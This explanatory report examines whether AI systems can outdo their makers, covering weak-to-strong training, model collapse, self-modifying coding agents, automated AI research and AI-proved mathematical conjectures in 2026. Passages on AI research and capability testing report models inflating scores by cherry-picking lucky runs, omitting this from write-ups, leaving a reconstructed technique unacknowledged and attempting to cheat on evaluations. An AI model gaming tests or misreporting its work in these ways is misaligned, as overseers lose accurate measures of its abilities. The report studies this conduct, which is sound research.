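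They call the voting effect skill denoising. Each writer knew a random 20% of the facts and had false beliefs about the rest. A model trained on 100 of these writers answered more than 80% of the questions correctly. The vote worked because each question had many possible wrong answers. About 20 writers gave the right answer to a typical question, while the other 80 scattered their votes among the wrong ones. On yes-or-no questions, a vote among writers who were right 20% of the time would nearly always have been wrong.

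Skill selection depends on people writing mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer and a doctor are each right 90% of the time on their own subject and 50% of the time on the other's. On a test that covers both subjects equally, each scores 70%. If each wrote half the training text on each subject, a faithful imitator would also score 70%. If each wrote 80% of the text on their own subject, the imitator would score 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%, without any voting.

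In Abreu and colleagues' experiment, a model could reach nearly perfect accuracy even when each writer knew only 1% of the facts, as long as there were enough writers and they wrote mostly about their own subjects.

In the third way, skill generalization, the model combines facts known to different writers. For example, one writer knows which company employs a certain woman, and another knows which city the company is in, but neither can name the city where her employer is based. The model answered 34% of such questions correctly, compared with 20% for a shortcut based on the most common answers. When it wrote out the intermediate step, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing out the step turns the problem into separate questions that individual writers could answer.

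All three ways require sources that differ in their mistakes, subjects or pieces of knowledge. If a thousand writers share a false belief, the model is likely to learn it too. The scheme does not cover the discovery of skills that none of the sources had. AlphaZero discovered such skills in chess by playing rather than by imitating.

### A weak teacher and a strong student

The teacher can also be another AI. In 2023 Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI used correct answers to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on a task. They then had GPT-2 label new examples and trained the much larger GPT-4 on those labels. Moniri and Hassani (2025) write in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that GPT-4 outperformed GPT-2 in some settings, although it learned the task only from GPT-2's imperfect labels.

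This result is less surprising given that GPT-4 had already learned far more from its own training text than GPT-2 had. The labels may have done more to show GPT-4 which task to do than how to do it. Although the experiment shows that a student can do better than a weak teacher's labels, it does not show that GPT-2 produced something smarter than itself.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, investigated where the improvement comes from. They paired four small teachers with three larger students, which made 12 pairs, and trained each pair on 15 language tasks. The average results were:

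| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Teacher | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the teacher's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct answers | 86.3% |

Students gained most on tasks where they and their teachers made different mistakes. Goel and colleagues measured this by calculating how much more two models agreed than they would by chance. The correction for chance is necessary because accurate models often agree even when their errors are independent. Two such models that are each right 90% of the time are both right or both wrong in 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of cases.

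The gain tended to fall as similarity rose, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of this reflected differences in accuracy between teacher and student, and accounting for them weakened the correlation to −0.35. Complementary knowledge therefore predicts the gain only moderately, and a correlation cannot show that it causes the gain.

On questions where the teacher was right and the student trained on correct answers was wrong, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 42% of the time. This suggests that it had picked up some of the teacher's knowledge. On questions where the teacher was wrong and the student trained on correct answers was right, the label-trained student was right 72% of the time, so it often relied on its own knowledge instead of copying the teacher's mistakes.

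A student can sometimes be more accurate than its teacher even without extra knowledge. Suppose a teacher estimates many quantities, and each estimate is the true value plus random noise. The true values and the noise both have a mean of zero and a variance of 1, so the teacher's average squared error is 1. A student that learns these estimates but halves them all has an average squared error of ½, with ¼ from shrinking the true values and ¼ from the remaining noise. The student does better because the teacher's estimates were not adjusted for noise.

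Moniri and Hassani analyse a standard statistical method that shrinks estimates in this way. They prove that a student using the same method cannot outperform a teacher that has shrunk its estimates by the best amount or more. When a student does outperform its teacher, it only makes better use of the teacher's information, so the data-processing inequality still holds.

Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models and found that the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. If this trend continues, a model trained on another's outputs may gain less from the other's complementary knowledge.

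### When a model learns from its own output

A model that trains on its own output has a teacher with the same blind spots. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov, Sina Alemohammad and their respective colleagues reported experiments in which repeating this training led to model collapse. According to Li and colleagues, who review this work, the damage is worst when generated data gradually replace real data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found in the same year that including real data in every round of training can reduce the damage.

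A calculation shows why keeping the old data helps. Suppose someone estimates the average height in a country from 100 people. A program invents 100 heights around that estimate, makes a new estimate from the invented heights alone, and repeats this. Each round adds a new sampling error of about the same size, so the expected squared error of the hundredth estimate is 100 times that of the first.

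Suppose that each generation keeps all the earlier data, including the 100 real heights. The new error counts for only half in the second estimate, a third in the third, and so on. The expected squared error is that of the first estimate multiplied by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., a sum that never exceeds about 1.65. Keeping the data prevents collapse, but no later estimate is expected to be better than the first, because no new people have been measured.

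A model also needs a selection criterion to improve, but the criterion does not have to be precise. Li and colleagues used an AI judge to check whether answers met a list of requirements, and had it score 1,000 answers 16 times each. The judge gave the same verdicts all 16 times for only 24% of the answers. Yet a model trained with this judge did well even on unfamiliar kinds of task. They attribute this to the judge's errors being largely random and cancelling out, as the blunders of weak chess players do in a vote.

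A consistent error does more harm. Li and colleagues trained a judge to recognise correct solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and logic. By accident, all the correct examples were long answers from one family of models, and all the wrong ones were short answers from another. The judge learned to recognise length and style instead. Its training score kept rising while its accuracy on a balanced test stopped improving, and its written reasoning gave no sign of the problem. Accuracy began to rise again after the team balanced the examples.

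Using a different AI as the judge does not guarantee independence either. Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour models that make the same mistakes as they do. One Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model as 71% correct and a larger Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test with known answers, the small model scored 41% and the larger one 51%. A system that chose its successor by this judge's marks would have picked the worse model.

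### What separates success from failure

The successful learners all had some way to correct their teachers' mistakes or go beyond what their teachers knew. This could be the result of a game, other teachers who made different mistakes, knowledge from earlier training, or a better way of handling noise. Without any of these, more training on the same material can only keep the learner at the same level or make it worse. A learner can tolerate random errors in the correction, but systematic errors teach it the wrong thing.

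Each victory in these experiments was at a single task, so none of them shows that a machine is smarter than its maker. More such victories would not settle the question either, because people chose each task, supplied its rules or answers, and trained a separate learner for it.

Being smarter requires breadth, and skill selection comes closest to providing it. Abreu and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that discusses cryptography, international law and Dostoevsky equally well, which few people can do. Such a model could outperform any one of the people whose writing it was trained on across a wide range of tasks. But if it learned only by selection, it can only give answers that at least one of those people already knew. Of the learners in these experiments, only AlphaZero clearly discovered things that nobody had known, and it did so only in board games.

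## Experiments with programs that improve their own code or training

AlphaZero became better at chess than the DeepMind programmers who made it, but the training procedure they wrote for it stayed the same throughout. Other researchers have built programs that rewrite part of themselves, test the result and repeat the process from the new version.

The conclusions these experiments can support depend on which part of its code or training the program may change, who or what judges the change, how much performance rises, and whether the program also gets better at making changes. If its performance rises but it gets no better at making changes, the program has improved itself repeatedly but not recursively.

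### Eurisko and STOP

Eurisko, which the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980, used rules of thumb that could also modify one another. It helped Lenat design a fleet that won a national war-game tournament in 1981, although he regularly weeded out its bad ideas. Each rule had a score for its usefulness. One rule reached a high score by adding its own name to the record of valuable discoveries that other rules had made, which did not make the program better at anything.

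The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP) of 2023 was a program that used a language model to improve other programs, and it could also work on its own code. It was scored on the quality of the programs it produced. According to Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, STOP relied entirely on outside tests to decide which changes to keep. Zhang, Hu and colleagues object in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) that the score in such systems does not always measure the skills self-improvement requires. For instance, a program that gets better at writing poetry does not necessarily get better at rewriting its own code.

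### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine improves a coding agent, a program that gives a language model a programming task, runs the commands the model writes, and shows it the results until the task is done. The agent is tested on programming tasks, and changing its own code is also a programming task, so an agent that does better on the tests should also be better at modifying itself.

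Schmidhuber's original Gödel machine needed a proof before each rewrite, but this one needs only test results. It starts with an archive that contains a single simple agent, which can run commands and can view or overwrite whole files. It then repeats these steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
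2. The parent examines records of its own test attempts and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The new agent tries 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it tries 50 more, and the most promising agents try another 140.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

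The tasks came from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in Python software, each with tests that show whether a solution works. Over 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of tasks in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The best agents performed about as well as openly available agents designed by people, but not as well as the best commercial ones.

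The improvements were sensible but modest engineering. The first agent could only replace whole files, while later ones could view selected lines and replace a short passage. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and had a language model choose the best.

The language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench run, never changed. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues put the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the first agent, it scored 19%, but in the best evolved agent it scored 59.5%. The evolved code therefore also helped a model that the search had not used. But the search could not have produced the better model, which people had to supply, along with the tests and the procedure for choosing parents.

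Two comparisons help to explain the gains. In one, the first agent made all the changes, and improved agents made none. Progress soon tapered off, which suggests that the later agents were better at making changes. In the other, the program kept only the latest working agent. It also did worse, because one bad edit made every later improvement harder.

The archive protects against such accidents. In the SWE-bench run, the line of agents that led to the winner twice dropped in score before recovering. SICA, another self-improving coding agent from 2025, edits its whole codebase but does not explore from a wide archive. In a later comparison, it ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget and could no longer modify itself. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) lists saturation of the agent's framework as SICA's critical negative result.

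### Judging a change by its descendants

A high-scoring agent is not necessarily a good starting point for further changes. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) judge an agent together with all its descendants.

Suppose that agent A passes 6 of 10 tasks, but its two offspring pass only 4 and 5. Agent B passes only 4, but its two offspring pass 7 each. Choosing by individual scores favours A over B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine adds up each family's results, which gives 15 passes out of 30 for A and 18 out of 30 for B, so it is more likely to modify B again. Formally, its estimate of an agent's long-run value is

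passes in the family / (passes in the family + failures in the family)

A new agent has no descendants, so at first the estimate is just its own score. The program also adds some randomness to its choices so that it sometimes picks families with few results. It can test an agent on one task at a time and stop early if the results are poor, whereas the Darwin machine gives every new agent a batch of tests straight away.

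The Huxley machine's estimates predicted long-run success much better than the scores that earlier systems used. Their correlation with long-run success was 0.78 on SWE-bench and 0.63 on Polyglot, compared with between 0.27 and 0.44 for the scores used by the Darwin machine and SICA. The Huxley machine's best agent reached 56.7% on SWE-bench, while the two older systems reached 53.3% and 50%. The lead is small, but the Huxley machine also needed less than half the computing time.

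Wang, Piękos and colleagues prove that a program given the exact long-run value of every change could make the same choices as Schmidhuber's machine. The proof assumes that only the final agent matters, that the program can repeat tests without affecting later results, and that searching for proofs uses no resources. In practice, the program can only roughly estimate that value from the descendants it has already produced. The estimate also covers only programming tests, so it doesn't measure whether a family of programs is getting better at anything else.

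### Letting the judge improve as well

A fixed test eventually stops distinguishing good agents from better ones, and some tasks, such as writing research papers, have no automatic test at all. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the evaluator improves too. In the programming experiments, one agent writes code, a second reviews it, and the system modifies both. The name comes from the Red Queen hypothesis in biology, which holds that each species must keep adapting because its competitors do.

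If a coder and the reviewer that grades it change together, a rising score may only mean that the reviewer has become more lenient. The Red Queen machine therefore divides the search into periods and keeps the same reviewer for all the coders within each period. Meanwhile, the search develops rival reviewers and tests them on a fixed collection of code changes already known to have been accepted or rejected. At the end of the period, a rival replaces the current reviewer only if it does better on that collection.

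The program then deletes every grade that depended on the old reviewer and recalculates the value of each family. It still estimates long-run value from descendants, as the Huxley machine does. After a change of reviewer, the ranking of agents shifted and never returned to the old order, whereas it hardly moved when the program kept the old grades.

Iacob and colleagues also limit the damage from a mistaken replacement. If every reviewer's measured accuracy is within 2 percentage points of its true accuracy on the collection, a new reviewer can be at most 4 points worse than the old one. This guarantee covers only accuracy on the collection.

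They tested the system with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on DeepSWE, a set of long software engineering tasks. During the search, the model ran at low reasoning effort, a setting that limits how much it works through a problem before acting. The table shows how many unseen tasks the best agents solved.

| Reasoning effort | GPT-6 Astra in a simple agent | Best agent from a search with a fixed judge | Best agent from the Red Queen search |
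|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 68.8% | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Medium | 76.8% | 78.6% | 85.7% |
| High | 83.0% | 82.1% | 85.7% |

At low effort, the Red Queen agent's solve rate was 7 percentage points higher than that of the agent from the search with a fixed judge, and 13 points higher than the simple agent's. At high effort, its lead over the simple agent shrank to less than 3 points. Much of the gain therefore seems to have come from replacing thinking that the model could do anyway, though getting the same result with less thinking is still an improvement.

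The results on writing are harder to interpret. A panel of four AI reviewers accepted an average of 40.5% of the papers from the best Red Queen writer, compared with 21.8% from a writer whose judge stayed fixed. But one reviewer accepted 86% of the Red Queen papers and another only 5%, so the average depends heavily on which reviewers are on the panel. One of the four also came from the same search as the writer.

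On mathematical proofs, the best evolved agent averaged 4.33 points out of 7, while a system designed by people averaged 4.07. Without the grader that the search had produced, the averages were 4.03 and 4.08. The system designed by people also got full marks more often, 55% of the time compared with 48%. The evolved agent roughly matched the human design but did not clearly surpass it.

The search can also correct a biased judge. One reviewer from the search with a fixed judge accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. Iacob and colleagues then rewarded new reviewers for rejecting AI-written papers that an earlier reviewer had accepted. This produced a reviewer that accepted both kinds at similar rates and still agreed with 80% of the known decisions. However, the reward was the same whether the rejected papers were good or bad, so a judge selected this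 way might hold back an AI writer that became better than people.

### Measuring the ability to improve

All these searches rely on outside evidence, and even the Red Queen machine has to check its reviewers against decisions it cannot change. But the searches measure how well an agent does its tasks, not how well it could improve an agent for a new kind of work. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured that second ability directly in *Hyperagents*.

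A hyperagent is a program made of a task agent, which does the work, and a meta agent, which rewrites both the task agent and itself. The original Darwin machine could not change the procedure that produced the instructions for each improvement. People had designed that procedure for programming, and it failed on other tasks until they rewrote it for each one.

The researchers first let hyperagents improve themselves at predicting whether a conference would accept a research paper and at designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot. They then moved the hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. To measure how well a meta agent could improve task agents, they kept it fixed, gave it 50 attempts to produce a better task agent, and recorded the gain in accuracy on unseen solutions. The table shows the median of five runs.

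| What the search inherited from earlier runs | Gain in accuracy after 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 points |
| An agent from a Darwin machine that people had adapted to the earlier tasks | 0 points |
| A hyperagent's task agent only | 10 points |
| A hyperagent's meta agent only | 62 points |
| Both parts of a hyperagent | 63 points |

Almost all the benefit came from the meta agent. It had added code to record each version's score and keep notes on what had worked. One note described a change that had made a paper reviewer far too generous, accepting 94% of papers, and how to correct it. Keeping such records is useful for almost any task, whereas a checklist for reviewing papers is of little use in grading mathematics.

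The jump from 0 to 63 points exaggerates the gain. The first agent scored zero partly because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the improvement came from learning how to submit an answer. The advantage from earlier experience also shrank with time. In a longer comparison of 200 attempts, with the meta agents free to change, hyperagents with earlier experience reached 64% and those without it reached 61%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experience clearly helped early in the search, but there is little evidence that it raised the level the search could eventually reach.

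### Changing the model's training

The agents in these experiments rewrote the code around a language model but did not change the model's weights. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that a future Darwin machine could rewrite its own training program, but they did not try this because training a large model is expensive.

Some smaller systems do change their weights. In the loop that Wang, Li and colleagues ran, where accuracy peaked in the fourth round, the part that wrote mathematics problems received a reward based on how far the other part's answers agreed. If p is the share of answers that match the most common one, the reward is

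1 − 2 × |p − ½|

before a deduction for repetitive problems. If 5 out of 10 answers agree, the reward is 1. If 9 agree, it is 0.2, and if all 10 agree, it is zero. The reward therefore favours problems at the edge of the model's ability. After the peak, accuracy held up for a few rounds and then began to decline in the ninth. Five other methods went through a similar rise, plateau and fall. Wang, Li and colleagues recommend stopping when two rounds in a row contain little new material, or continuing with data from outside.

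In *Continually Self-Improving AI*, a Stanford doctoral thesis, Yang (2026) argues that people limit today's models in three ways. The models learn slowly from small, specialised collections of text, depend on a finite supply of human writing, and are trained with methods that human researchers found. Yang tried to loosen each limit in turn.

In the first experiment, a language model turned a small collection of texts into a much larger and more varied one, which made the original contents easier to learn. This is consistent with the data-processing inequality, since a human reader may also learn more from ten explanations of a theorem than from one. In the second experiment, a model used a fixed supply of human text to generate extra training data for itself, without copying from a more fully trained model.

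In the third experiment, AI systems proposed changes to training methods, and an automatic system implemented and tested them. According to Yang, this let AI explore more methods than researchers could by hand. A search that tries thousands of variations can find a better method than a researcher who has time to try twenty, even if the researcher's ideas are better on average.

### AI systems as AI researchers

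Inventing a much better training method may take more than trying many variations. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested whether current models could do it. Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and asked them to invent a training technique that would beat a strong existing one. The yardstick was a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had no internet access and had to do everything themselves, from finding ideas to analysing the results.

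Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous reading. But it slowed training, and at equal training time it achieved only 15%. It appeared to be based on earlier methods that Sol had access to. In the full report of the same name, Owen (2026) puts Fable 5 at 2%, which is no real improvement.

Both models also inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and using the luckiest scores. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 identical runs will average almost 1.9 points above the true level. Fable 5 described some of its runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model, but its final write-up mentioned them only in passing. Sol's write-up did not mention its own repeated runs. The models had found a way to raise the score without doing the task, like the rule in Eurisko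 that received credit for other rules' discoveries.

Newer models scored higher, but they had probably seen the human paper in training. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly reconstructing the published technique, which it did not acknowledge. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce the technique and gave up after several failed experiments. None fully matched the original result, so carrying out the idea was difficult even for models that knew it. However, the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models do far better than those from a year earlier.

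Even this task had a clear numerical goal, which much of AI research lacks. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that success on narrow tasks with easily checked answers has encouraged premature talk of recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested more open-ended work by giving AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing for each. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original authors, who judged the results, rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are too few for a reliable success rate, but they show that good engineering can still lead to poor research.

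Cheating also makes it hard to measure how capable these models are. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a human would need for the programming tasks that a model can complete half the time. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that METR's estimate for Sol was about 11 hours if it counted attempts at cheating as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered neither figure reliable. It concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and development.

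AI systems have done better at refining existing methods. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, Muon, a new technique developed by humans, cut the time from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes (21%), according to *An apple picking model for AI R and D*. AI helped with four recent improvements in the contest. In another case, an AI system made a calculation used in AlphaFold over 15% faster than the best human versions. The experts who set the problem said its strategy was similar to that of the best human entries, "but executed better". Many well-executed refinements of known ideas can still add up to a large gain, especially if machines can make them continuously.

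By August 2026, programs that improve their own code or training had not visibly changed the overall pace of such improvements. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that the discovery of security flaws had accelerated sharply and mathematical discovery more mildly, but that the search for faster or more efficient methods had not accelerated dramatically. The comparison covers only public discoveries, but OpenAI's records, published in November, show much faster progress in pretraining since early 2026.

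### One step of recursion

*Hyperagents* shows one step of recursive self-improvement, if the term only means that a system's changes to itself make it better at producing further improvements. Its programs rewrote their own meta agents, and the new meta agents were better than the original at producing task agents for a new kind of work. The Darwin machine provides weaker evidence of the same kind, because its progress tapered off when improved agents were not allowed to make the changes. The other experiments show either repeated self-improvement checked by an outside test or a loop that failed without one.

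A single step does not show whether later gains will grow or shrink. To show that the recursion continues, the researchers would have to measure the ability to improve after each of several rounds and find that it kept rising. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say they have not established self-accelerating or unlimited improvement.

One likely reason the gains shrink is that the language model is frozen. Better tools and notes help an agent use more of its model's ability, but each improvement leaves less for the next one to draw on. A better model would raise that limit, but inventing methods to train one is currently the part of the loop that AI systems do least well without people.

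## What AI systems at work in 2026 have done beyond their makers' ability

AI systems may still be poor at inventing ways to train their successors, but in the second half of 2026 they solved famous mathematical problems that nobody had been able to solve, including the people who built the systems. Open problems are a good way to compare a machine with its makers because the model cannot have copied the solution from its training text, unless somebody had already solved the problem in a paper that everyone overlooked.

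### Waves and needles

In 1991 the mathematician Christopher Sogge made a conjecture about how waves focus. If someone drops a large hoop flat onto a still pond, one of the ripples travels inwards. Its energy has to fit into a smaller and smaller ring, so the ripple grows taller. In an idealised pond, a ripple 1 millimetre high at a radius of 100 centimetres is 10 millimetres high at a radius of 1 centimetre. It then passes through the centre and spreads out again, so it is more than 5 millimetres high for only 4% of the trip in and out.

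Waves that start with more complicated shapes can focus in many places at once. Sogge's local smoothing conjecture is that extreme focusing never lasts, whatever the starting shape, and that every wave is smoother by a specific amount when averaged over a stretch of time than at a single instant. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року* (2026), people had proved this for two dimensions in 2019. On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved it for every number of dimensions.

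The proof also settles two other well-known problems in every dimension, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. One is Stein's restriction conjecture, which also concerns how waves can concentrate. The other is the Kakeya conjecture, about a needle that has to turn until it has pointed in every direction. On a flat surface, sliding the needle back and forth as it turns can make the area it sweeps out as small as one likes. The conjecture is that if the needle has some thickness, the room it needs shrinks only very slowly as the needle gets thinner.

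Kakeya's conjecture about needles bears on waves because a wave is a sum of narrow beams, each travelling in a straight line. If needles pointing in all directions could fit into very little space, the beams could too, and the wave would stay focused for longer than Sogge's conjecture allows. A proof of Sogge's conjecture therefore also proves Kakeya's. By 2025, people had proved Kakeya's conjecture only up to three dimensions.

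### What a proof checker settles

The day after the models found the proof, OpenAI had a version in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs. A theorem in Lean is an exact statement, and its proof is code. A small checking program accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules of logic, from the axioms or from something already proved. The check is the same whether a person or a model wrote the code, so nobody has to rely on OpenAI's claim that the proof is correct.

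People still have to check that the statement in Lean is the one they meant. For example, Lean's basic counting numbers have no negatives, so 3 − 5 comes out as 0. The equation (n − 5) + 5 = n is true in ordinary arithmetic, but if someone copies it from a paper into Lean without allowing for this, it becomes false for n = 3, and a model can correctly disprove the Lean version. Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend* describes such cases on Left to Solve, a website where volunteers lend their AI agents to open problems. The site lists solutions to wrongly stated problems in a separate category.

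The Lean code can also prove the right theorem by a different route from the accompanying paper. In September 2026 an OpenAI model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, sometimes break down and give infinite speeds. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not match the written one (*OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hindustan Times, 2026). Hansen thinks the Lean code solves the problem. The mismatch makes the result harder to learn from but not less certain.

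OpenAI published both the text and the Lean code for local smoothing. It has not yet released a 1,147-page proof about Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics. A committee of five physicists is holding that proof back until they are convinced it is correct, so outsiders cannot yet judge it.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The most famous result of the year concerns prime numbers. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. For a million, it gives about 78,628, while the true count is 78,498. Bernhard Riemann's 1859 hypothesis implies that the error at a million cannot exceed about 550, and that this limit stays close to the square root of the number however high one counts.

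On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He had worked on it with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. The next day the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its library of already proved mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof, in a statement quoted in Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman* (2026). International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved the right statement, and that separate checkers then validated the proof.

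*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by the blogger thezvi, reproduces much of Alpöge's note announcing the result. Alpöge wrote that he had steered the work towards combining two ideas that already worked together in a simpler setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Alpöge is an expert in the subject and works for the laboratory that built Claude, so this is an unusually direct comparison between a machine and a maker. He admits he does not yet understand all the arguments.

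This is not evidence that Claude would have found the proof alone. Anthropic says a staff member had earlier simply asked a research version of Claude to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it made progress on a related question. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the points the hypothesis is about lie where Riemann said they do, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. By November, Alpöge was choosing the direction, and an OpenAI model had proved a weaker version, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's timeline starts with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October.

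The proof's enormous length is a poor measure of how far it is beyond people. Alpöge called the code "full of garbage obviously", and others have since cut it to 300,000 lines, or 76,000 with extreme effort, according to Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?*. Mathematicians are starting to understand it, much as grandmasters could learn some of AlphaZero's ideas.

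### How many problems, and how many failures

Individual successes could be unrepresentative, so the overall count matters. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months before December 2026, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025 together. The previous record for a whole year was four. Ranking by mentions prevents anyone from choosing problems that make AI look good, though it measures fame rather than difficulty. Some of the recent solutions came from people who had a great deal of help from AI, rather than from AI alone.

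djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results on the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Some had suspected that AI mostly finds counterexamples, since a single failing case refutes a conjecture about infinitely many cases, and a machine can test a great many. OpenAI (2026) did announce a refutation in May, on a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart.

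In early December, OpenAI disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture with a counterexample, a space that can be stretched into a four-dimensional sphere only by creasing it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) points out that the Lean proof covers one such space, while the accompanying papers argue that there are infinitely many.

OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, also gives a rough failure rate. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave one model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372.

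| Outcome | Problems | Share of those attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Full solution, by OpenAI's count | about 234 | 6% |
| Special cases solved | about 100 | 2.5% |
| Other published progress | about 38 | 1% |
| Nothing published | about 3,628 | 91% |

The model solved 6% of the problems, all of which had resisted every human attempt. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) notes that it worked mostly from a single prompt and used about three hours of computing for each solution it found. With more prompting or computing time, it might well have solved more. OpenAI has not released data on the failures, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), so outsiders cannot tell which kinds of problem the model failed to solve.

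The release also shows how much the checker contributes. About 42% of the 372 papers came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three papers, none of which had such a proof, and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider such repairs normal at the frontier of mathematics. Without an outside test, though, the model's confidence would have been the only guide to which papers were wrong.

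### Whose ideas the machines used

These results show that a machine can exceed each of its makers at hard intellectual work. No programmer at OpenAI could have proved the local smoothing conjecture, and as far as anyone knows, neither could the whole staff working without AI. It is much harder to say whether the models have also exceeded all the people whose writing they were trained on.

Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) reports that the mathematician Roman Sauer found his favourite trick in OpenAI's solutions to two problems which, in his words, "could not be farther apart". The trick is to replace a curved space with a certain object from another branch of mathematics. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert extended the work in a later paper. Both papers also appeared in OpenAI's solutions. The model had presumably read about the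 trick, but nobody had thought of using it on these problems. Abreu and colleagues saw something similar on a tiny scale, when a model combined facts that no single writer knew.

If the creator is everything those people had written down, the model has gone beyond it, because the solutions were not there, though a written record cannot try to solve problems. If the creator is the people themselves, the model should be compared with what they could do by working together on the same problems, which nobody has organised. Genewein and colleagues' standard for superintelligence is tens of thousands of coordinated experts spending ten years on one problem, and there is no real example of that to measure a machine against.

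The Riemann hypothesis comes closest, because so many able people tried it for 167 years. But Alessandro Maria Masullo had been writing his own proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. His draft of about 900 pages still has gaps. If he can close them, a person was perhaps only a year or two behind the machine, and if he can't, that will be weak evidence that the problem was out of human reach.

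Credit is also hard to divide when people and machines work together. Epoch AI keeps a list of problems for testing AI systems and counts one as solved by AI only if the core ideas clearly came from the AI. It declined to count one solution because an author said that separating the human reasoning from the machine's would be practically impossible. In the Navier–Stokes case, Scientific American reports that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster accused OpenAI of taking up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem. OpenAI denied the accusation.

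OpenAI seeks no academic credit for its models' October discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics. According to Engadget's *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*, it has asked the outside experts explaining some of the results to credit the researchers whose ideas the models drew on. Tracing those ideas to their sources could show how often the models recombined published ideas and how often they produced new ones, but not whether people would have made the same combinations.

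### Physics, persuasion and code

To be smarter than its makers, a machine has to outperform them at much more than mathematics. In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert up to a day. It got 49 right, at an average cost of less than $3. Several of its answers were initially marked wrong because of mistakes in the human solutions. A test can therefore underrate a machine that is better than the people who wrote the answers. The experts here could find their errors, but in a field without exact calculations they might have left the machine's answers marked wrong.

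All 50 problems were well defined, but producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity is a more open-ended task. According to Defector, an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, trying to do it and failed. People have not succeeded either. Even a consistent theory would need experiments to show whether it describes the universe.

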